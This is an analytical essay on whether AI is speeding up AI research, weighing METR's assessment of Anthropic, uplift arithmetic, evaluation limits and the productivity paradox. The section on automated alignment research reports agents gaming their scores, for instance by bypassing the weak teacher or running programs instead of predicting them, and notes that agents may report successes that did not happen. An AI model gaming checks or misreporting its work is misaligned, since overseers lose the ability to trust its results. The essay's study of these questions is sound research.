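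The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll was a fourfold productivity uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be just as happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

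### Working backwards from doubled progress

The conversion can also run in the other direction. Starting from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as before, Cotra works out how large the labour uplift must have been. Her estimate is about ten. It takes four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. *AI caused the doubling.* METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so Cotra has to take this on trust.
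2. *Better algorithms did all the speeding up.* Capabilities grow because laboratories use more computing power for training and because they find "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computing power. If training computing kept growing at its old pace, the multipliers had to come more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
3. *Labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1.* Output then grows with the square root of labour, so the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in multipliers, or between four and nine.
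4. *Ideas get harder to find.* Months of faster progress use up the easier improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Keeping up the new pace takes a larger uplift than reaching it did, which brings the estimate to perhaps ten.

For the second step, suppose that algorithms and training computing each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If computing's contribution stays the same, doubling the total rate requires the contribution from algorithms to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds, their contribution must grow to 2.5 times what it was.

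Changing the third step has the largest effect. With an elasticity of 2, the uplift at that stage would be 3.3 to 6 instead of 4 to 9. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. So if AI labour did double progress at Anthropic, the strongest form of the computing bottleneck hypothesis is wrong, or at least the bottleneck wasn't yet binding in 2026. We would then learn more about the elasticity from that measurement than we can from Whitfill and Wu's data.

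Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. But such self-reports tend to be too high, and her calculation could easily have produced five or twenty, so the match may be partly luck.

Cotra's second and third assumptions also convert the labour uplifts from other studies into progress speed-ups. The two right-hand columns suppose that algorithms contributed half or two-thirds of progress before AI. They leave out the fourth step, so they show the speed-up when the uplift first arrives:

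| Labour uplift | Speed-up in algorithms | Progress speed-up (half) | Progress speed-up (two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

An uplift of 1.3, about what METR's survey suggests after correcting for overconfidence, would barely be noticeable in a laboratory's results. With Kwa's figure of 2.8, progress that used to take a year would arrive a few months sooner, but neither uplift would eliminate a flaw that is hard to fix.

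### Time for each round, and whether the gains compound

The time each round of improvement takes also limits progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from advanced AI, calls this the *generation time* and explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it varies enormously. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick rounds soon run out of things to improve because they affect only a small part of the system.

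For example, suppose a round consists of three months of research followed by three months of training and testing a new model. If the research becomes ten times faster and the rest doesn't change, the round shrinks from 6 months to 3.3, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (an instance of Amdahl's law). If each round still improved the model by the same proportion, progress would settle at a faster, steady rate. Ord thinks this pattern is quite plausible but doesn't find it reassuring, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

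AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each improvement in AI made research sufficiently more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that threshold at 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Claude gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If its users' productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's poll suggested, each point raised it by about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold rise.

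They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But they also think the return per point is increasing, so an average over 16 points probably understates the return on the latest ones. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, write that they found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

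The gains might instead come in bursts. If low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no AI can more than double its efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but its speed there is a poor guide to how soon anyone will reach the high ones.

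### What happens when evaluation is cheap

Even when agents can devise and run hundreds of experiments, somebody still has to work out which results are right. The best illustration is the Anthropic project in which agents did far better than two researchers on a problem in AI safety. The problem was how to train models that are more capable than the people training them, which people may one day have to do. In the project, a small model stood in for the people and taught a larger model by labelling examples, often wrongly.

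Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this in parallel for five days. Each one proposed methods, trained models, sent its predictions to a server for scoring and posted its findings on a shared forum. The copies closed 97% of the gap between the small model's performance and the larger one's best. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two researchers closed 23% after spending their week tuning four published methods.

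The project's design removed most of the usual bottlenecks. The models were so small that each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, and that most problems in the field are much less neat. The result shows what AI labour can do when experiments are quick and evaluation is unlimited, so it is close to an upper limit for research in general.

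The agents' methods also worked less well on tasks further from the original one. The best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best closed 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic suspects the trial was too limited, since it tested only one idea with a simple form of scoring. But agents that tune a method against one small model may well find tricks that work only on that model, which is the reason to think some experiments have to be large.

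Some agents got good scores without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the larger model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether programs worked, but it ran them instead. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries, but catching them required people who understood what the score was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in this field is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

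A follow-up in August 2026 went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten known flaws in small models and found methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of the ten flaws, compared with 72% for the released version. April's failure to transfer was therefore not a general rule, although the comparison covers only flaws that already had tests.

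### Why truthfulness is harder to score than speed

Hallucination was one of the ten flaws. The agents closed these shares of the gap to a perfect score:

| Flaw | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a faulty measure of success | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

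Agents closed between 41% and 67% of the gap on the other four flaws, so the three on which they made the least progress all concern truthfulness. This ranking is only weak evidence that truthfulness problems are harder to fix, because the scores come from different tests and different small models, and deception, which also involves false statements, was much easier to reduce. Still, agents closed 40% of the gap on hallucination within two days of work, so AI can clearly speed up research on this flaw, contrary to what critics who call it unfixable would expect. However, hallucination here meant making claims that a supplied document doesn't support, which a grader can check by reading the document.

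False statements from memory are harder to score than program speed. In Anthropic's speed test, a computer times the program and checks its output within minutes, without human help. Scoring truthfulness requires someone to establish the correct answers first. For the obscure facts that good models still get wrong, this means paying experts to write questions and correct the faulty ones, as Artificial Analysis had to do when it revised its test.

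The score must also penalise needless abstention, or an agent could succeed by making the model abstain on everything. As models improve, the remaining errors become rare, and reductions in them become harder to detect. By the standard formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a cut in false answers from 4% to 3% needs about 5,300 questions for each version of the model, though fewer if both versions answer the same ones. By contrast, a researcher can usually detect a 25% gain in a program's speed by running it a few times.

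Automatic tests can mislead even in programming. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. A chatbot's answer to an open-ended question may contain dozens of claims, and no automatic test comes close to judging all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research more when the results are easy to verify. Ord makes a similar point about the models themselves, whose performance may level off in areas where training cannot reliably reward good answers. If they are right, capabilities could advance twice as fast overall while work on truthfulness sped up much less. The argument from slow fixes assumes that work on hallucination would speed up as much as research overall, and this possibility is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

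### Small error rates over long tasks

Unreliability also slows research directly. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100). Raising that chance to 50% requires getting each step right about 99.3% of the time, and raising it to 80% requires about 99.8%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real agents run tests, notice error messages and try again, so they do better than the formula predicts on tasks where mistakes are easy to detect. The formula is more accurate when a mistake goes unnoticed, for example when an agent invents a measurement at step 20 and builds on it for the next 80 steps.

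The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on how reliable it must be. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April project, completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, but its time horizon for an 80% success rate was only about 1 hour and 10 minutes. If the model had a constant chance of failing in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or nearly four hours, but it was only a tenth. Tasks of the same length evidently vary widely in difficulty for the model, which fails at some short ones and completes some very long ones. A manager therefore can't tell from a task's length whether to trust the result.

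How much time AI saves then depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a 12-hour task that it has a 50% chance of completing, and redoes the task by hand if it fails. If checking takes one hour, the researcher spends 7 hours on average (1 + 0.5 × 12), an uplift of 1.7. If checking takes four hours, the average is 10 hours and the uplift is 1.2. If it takes six, the agent saves no time. Where a computer can do the checking, the researcher can instead let the agent retry until it succeeds, which is another reason to expect AI to speed up some kinds of research far more than others.

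The researcher has to check every result because the agent may report a success that didn't happen. If the agent failed just as often but always reported the failure, the researcher could skip the checks, and the average would fall to 6 hours, an uplift of 2. A laboratory that wants faster research therefore has a strong reason to make its agents honest about their own work, even if its chatbot still guesses at facts such as people's birthdays.

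## Checking against measured progress inside AI laboratories

Chatbots' mistakes are at best an indirect sign of how fast AI research is going. A measurement of how quickly a laboratory's models improve, compared with the pace before AI helped much, should count for more than an inference from any one flaw. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt at this comparison so far.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

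The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

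The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date a model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Outsiders see a model only when the company releases it, by which time it may already have helped build its successor, and some models are never released. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

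Anthropic had already published its own estimate in August. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to measure further improvement. In the private version of the document, which METR read, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

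### How the capability index works

METR's public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is necessary because no single test stays useful for long enough. A test that was hard in March 2024 is too easy for the models of late 2026, and every 2024 model would have scored near zero on a test that is hard now.

Epoch AI's index gets around this by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then finds the numbers that best fit all the results, assuming that

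expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability is 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as other models have taken both tests.

Saturation also makes the index less reliable, because the formula counts a rise from 98% to 99% as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. If most of a leading model's scores are near 100%, a few faulty questions can noticeably change its place on the index.

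### Twice as fast, within a wide range

METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent trend was about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. METR's different estimates of the ratio were:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
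| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to fit and how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumed distribution produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

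METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that isn't public. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

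An unusually slow stretch before late 2025 would also exaggerate the ratio, and METR notes that Anthropic may have had one. If the company's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, for example, a pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

Anthropic may also have made one large jump rather than picked up its pace. Its Mythos models belong to a new family above Opus, previously its largest. If models had kept gaining 15 points a year and Mythos had added 14 points once, the year's total would still be 29. Only the following year's gain would distinguish the two explanations, since it would be 15 points after a one-time jump and 29 if the pace had increased.

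Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. That is hard to maintain because the later, unreleased models kept to the steeper line. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a combination of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the points quite well. That would be an acceleration, though smaller than a doubling.

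### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that preparing to test an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI they test many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

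We can use the 80% to separate AI's effect from the rest. If Anthropic progresses at twice the old pace, the acceleration is one extra unit of progress, of which AI supplies 0.8. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). The table repeats this for other figures:

| Pace relative to before | Faster than without AI, if AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
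|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

The lower share is a serious possibility. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a laboratory also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

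labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs double, labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and compute multiplies it by 1.37. Compute then accounts for 45% of the resulting doubling in progress, and removing 45% of METR's 80% leaves about 44% attributable to AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

The chips' contribution should be subtracted if Anthropic would have bought the same chips without AI. If it bought them because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, at least some of that contribution should be credited to AI.

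Davidson points out that another part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. This should not reassure anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, because if AI labour contributed less to the speed-up, each unit of research effort must have produced more than people thought, which also strengthens the feedback loop.

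### Judging evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

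Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and contrasts it with OpenAI, which has published detailed data on its own research. The complaint is fair, but it applies to some conclusions more than others. Readers can at least examine the AECI trend on METR's graph. They can't examine the reasons for the 80%, or much of the basis for another of METR's conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises that conclusion as no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

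How far to trust METR on the hidden evidence is a matter of judgement, and some facts about the process are reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access. The hidden evidence is also less decisive than readers might imagine, since METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations.

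On the other hand, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, and according to Mowshowitz its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. A finding is usually more credible when it goes against what the researchers expected. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

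Anthropic has mixed incentives. Faster research may appeal to investors, and the company filed to sell shares to the public the week before METR's assessment came out. Cotra notes that the filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But crossing that threshold also brings scrutiny, and in August the company had publicly given the more modest description of its estimate.

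### What the public trends add

Time horizons are a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of public models on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

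With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months, which is eightfold growth in a year, so the trend has sped up by a factor of only 1.1. The big change came around 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months. Time horizons therefore provide little independent evidence that the pace has doubled since October 2025.

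This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because time horizons cover public models from every developer, and the trend is too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, warned in a post for METR (2026) that people overstate its precision. He added that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone, since a model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

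Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in public data. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including its own index and METR's time horizon, and checked which curve best predicted results it had held back. If progress is speeding up, a curve that bends upwards should predict better than a straight line. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. People developed the new kind of training behind these models, which had begun to spread by late 2024. Capabilities can therefore accelerate without AI doing much of the research, so METR's guess about AI's share of it matters as much as its estimate of the pace.

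In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Naam wrote that the public data showed no signs of runaway acceleration. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate is consistent with METR's finding, since progress could double in speed and then settle at the new pace. His first claim is harder to assess from public data alone, because the clearest evidence for distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a single jump comes from models Anthropic hasn't released.

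### Does "twice as fast" mean anything?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit that stays the same size at every level. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a one-point gain on a benchmark may reflect a huge improvement at one level and a trivial one at another. On his view, the available scores therefore can't establish whether progress is exponential, steady or slowing down.

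Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 115 and 144 on an index. The gains are 15 and 29 points, so progress seems to have roughly doubled in speed. Another index could rank every model in the same order but score these three 100, 115 and 130, which would show no acceleration. We can't determine which index is right from the order of the models.

METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from changing an assumption about the scale, which shows how much this problem matters in practice. The pace increased under every version METR reported, which is somewhat reassuring, but Lewis could reply that METR tried only a few of the possible scales.

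A better reply is that some measures of progress have natural units. For example, a new training method might reach the same result with half the computing power. If laboratories used to find such a saving every year and now find one every six months, their methods are improving twice as fast, whatever the index shows. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually take this form. METR saw Anthropic's estimates, but the public can't, so Lewis's objection may be stronger against the public case than against the private one.

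The objection that measured progress depends on an assumed curve is weakest against measurements of flaws. If false answers fall from eight in 100 to four, the error rate has halved, whatever curve one assumes. A critic who wants to judge AI research by its results therefore has a good reason to prefer error rates to a capability index, provided that the test stays the same.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

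Naam's November essay has the strongest published evidence that the usual measures overstate AI's abilities. OpenAI and Google have released data on how well their models complete real tasks inside the companies. Naam compared these data with time horizons extrapolated from index scores, using an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

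The difference was larger still for the leading models of 1 September. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must have been about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

One objection he discusses is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the request makes no sense or a file is missing. This greatly affects results at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks are impossible for anyone, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). If more than 20% are impossible, its 80% horizon is zero however capable it is. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and Naam had little Anthropic data to test that.

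Naam also addresses a different question from METR, since he compares AI's performance with forecasts, while METR compares Anthropic's pace with its own past. A model can fall far short of an extravagant forecast and still improve twice as fast as its predecessors did. Naam does show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much messy, everyday research work a model can do.

### Tasks with clear answers

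METR's estimate applies only to *well-specified* tasks, which have a stated goal and a result that somebody can grade. This is the finding's most important limit for judging the argument from slow fixes. A one-sentence summary from AP (2026), that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omits it.

Progress has been fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, partly because reinforcement learning works best on them. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

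METR's November tests included some hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but there is no figure for the pace of that improvement to compare with METR's 1.9.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In a separate note on Anthropic's figures for automation, Narayanan writes that individual productivity is obvious at once, while scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Organisations may therefore mistakenly optimise for individual productivity. He expects people to hand AI any task clear enough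 to specify and to spend their own time on the work between those tasks, which remains a bottleneck.

Models hallucinate on both well-specified and open-ended tasks. Short factual questions with known answers are well specified, and the best models improved very quickly on AA-Omniscience, which consists of such questions. A long answer about a medical condition or a legal dispute is open-ended, and some of its claims may be matters of emphasis or interpretation. METR's finding gives us no reason to expect that errors in such answers are disappearing twice as fast as before.

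A capability index can rise while hallucination gets worse. Most popular tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses more will look more capable on an index built from such tests.

Suppose a chatbot makes 10 false statements per 100 answers, 5 on well-specified questions and 5 on open-ended ones, and ordinary research halves both kinds every two years. After one year at that pace, about 7.1 would remain. If research on the well-specified kind went twice as fast while the other kept its old pace, about 6 would remain, 2.5 on well-specified questions and 3.5 on open-ended ones. The laboratory could correctly report that its measured progress had doubled, but users would see only about one fewer false statement per 100 answers than at the ordinary pace.

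## Comparing with earlier technologies whose gains came late

AI may have doubled the pace of some research at Anthropic while users notice little difference, and economic history has precedents for such a gap. Economists use the term *productivity paradox* for cases where businesses invest heavily in a new technology for years but measured productivity doesn't rise. People who believe AI is accelerating research can cite the paradox in reply to the argument from slow fixes, since the missing results may only be late. But some of the past delays lasted decades, which is a problem for anyone who expects rapid acceleration soon.

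### Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (cited in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). American companies had been buying computers for decades by then, but labour productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, was growing much more slowly than in the years after the Second World War.

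The table shows the average growth of US labour productivity outside farming. The first three rates come from David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and the last two from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Statisticians have revised the older data since David used them, so the table is more reliable for the pattern than for the exact rates.

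| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1950–1972 | 3.1% |
| 1972–1988 | 1.3% |
| 1988–1996 | 0.8% |
| About 1995–2004 | Close to 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |

Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% annual growth and in about 84 years at 0.8%. The surge that many economists credit largely to computers began about eight years after Solow's remark and lasted about a decade.

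People living through the surge found it hard to recognise. In January 2000, several years into it, David put recent growth at only about 2% a year. He wrote that even optimistic academic economists were waiting to see whether it would last.

### Electric motors in factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, gave the best-known explanation of the paradox in a 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). He argued that computers were following the path of electric power, which had also taken decades to raise productivity.

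Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. David gives the first three shares below, and the last comes from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

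Productivity responded late. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades, during which manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 the gap widened abruptly to more than 5 percentage points a year. Devine's figures show that factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of work.

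Devine explains that in a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

Most early buyers of large electric motors used them to turn the same shafts their old engines had turned. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The owners had changed the power source but not how the factory worked. This was reasonable because the shafts were already in place and the staff knew how to maintain them.

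Engineers next tried *group drive*, in which a motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The large gains came with *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then place machines wherever the work required and run them only when needed. Without heavy shafts, factory buildings could also be lighter, and they didn't need several storeys to keep every machine close to the engine. But an owner could get most of these benefits only by rebuilding, and in the 1960s some older plants still used an electric motor to turn their line shafts.

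Arithmetic explains part of the delay. If electric drive halved a factory's costs, the rise in its share from 5% to 11% over five years would have lowered average costs by only about 3%. David shows that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after more than half of its potential users have adopted it. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve and is fastest at the halfway point, but later switches save the same amount from a lower average cost, so each reduces that average by a larger percentage. On a standard S-curve, a technology that halves costs adds most to productivity growth at 59% adoption.

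### Other explanations for the missing gains

Besides a lag, another possible explanation for the paradox is that the statistics missed the gains. David gives the example of airlines that began taking telephone reservations 24 hours a day, which helped customers without adding to measured output. But this would explain a slowdown only if the statistics missed more each year than they used to, since an error that stays the same size doesn't lower the growth rate. David thinks this could have happened, because new goods and services appear faster while a new technology is spreading.

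The gains may also have been confined to a few firms or industries. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* argues that computers did have an effect, but that it is visible only below the level of the whole economy. If firms that produce 5% of national output become 20% more productive, national productivity rises by just 1%. It may not rise at all if those firms use their computers mainly to take customers from one another.

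Finally, computers may have mattered less than people hoped. The first possible explanation that Triplett (1998) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense, because they made up a small share of the economy. David reports the economist Daniel Sichel's estimate that computer hardware and software contributed about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1987 and 1993. Hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its quantity grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. The estimate multiplies each share by its growth rate and adds the results. David accepts that the contribution was small but replies that this doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

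More computing power also didn't always mean more useful work. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft joked that software is a gas that "expands to fill its container", and many users never used most of the features that took up the extra capacity of their new machines.

All four explanations could apply to AI research. A laboratory may not have reorganised its work yet, or its gains may be in abilities that chatbot users rarely notice. The speed-up may be large at Anthropic and small elsewhere. Or much of the extra code AI writes may be worth little, in which case the sceptics are right.

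### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the lag and the measurement error in a theory they call the *productivity J-curve*. A company that adopts a major new technology has to train staff, redesign jobs and develop new products around it. This work is an investment that pays off later, but national statistics count the hours employees spend on it and largely miss what those hours produce. A valuable innovation can therefore seem to hurt productivity at first, as the newsletter Faster, Please! points out.

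For example, suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. All 100 then return to production and make $11 million of goods a year. If we value the redesign at the output the company gave up for it, the figures are:

| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | $0 | $10m |
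| 1 | $9m | $1m | $10m |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | $10m |
| 3 | $11m | $0 | $11m |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and jumps by 22% in the third, although total output never falls and the actual increase is 10%. The technology's benefit therefore appears too low in the statistics at first and too high later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like a J.

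The theory is easy to abuse, because a company in its second year looks the same whether its redesign is about to succeed or fail. If it fails, the $2 million was wasted. David warns that companies in such a transition can spend heavily on "blind alleys", so low productivity is not itself evidence that gains are coming.

AI laboratories could go through a similar dip. Researchers who spend a month building tools for AI agents have less time that month to improve the next model. An outsider who counted only model improvements would conclude that AI had slowed the laboratory down.

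### What the productivity statistics show for AI

The latest official figures are good but not extraordinary. US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Nonfarm productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from the weak years before 2020, but it hasn't reached the pace of the computer surge.

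The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the recovery. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, reports that productivity growth picked up at the beginning of 2023 and ran at 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT was a few weeks old when the acceleration began, so something else must have started it, even if AI contributed later.

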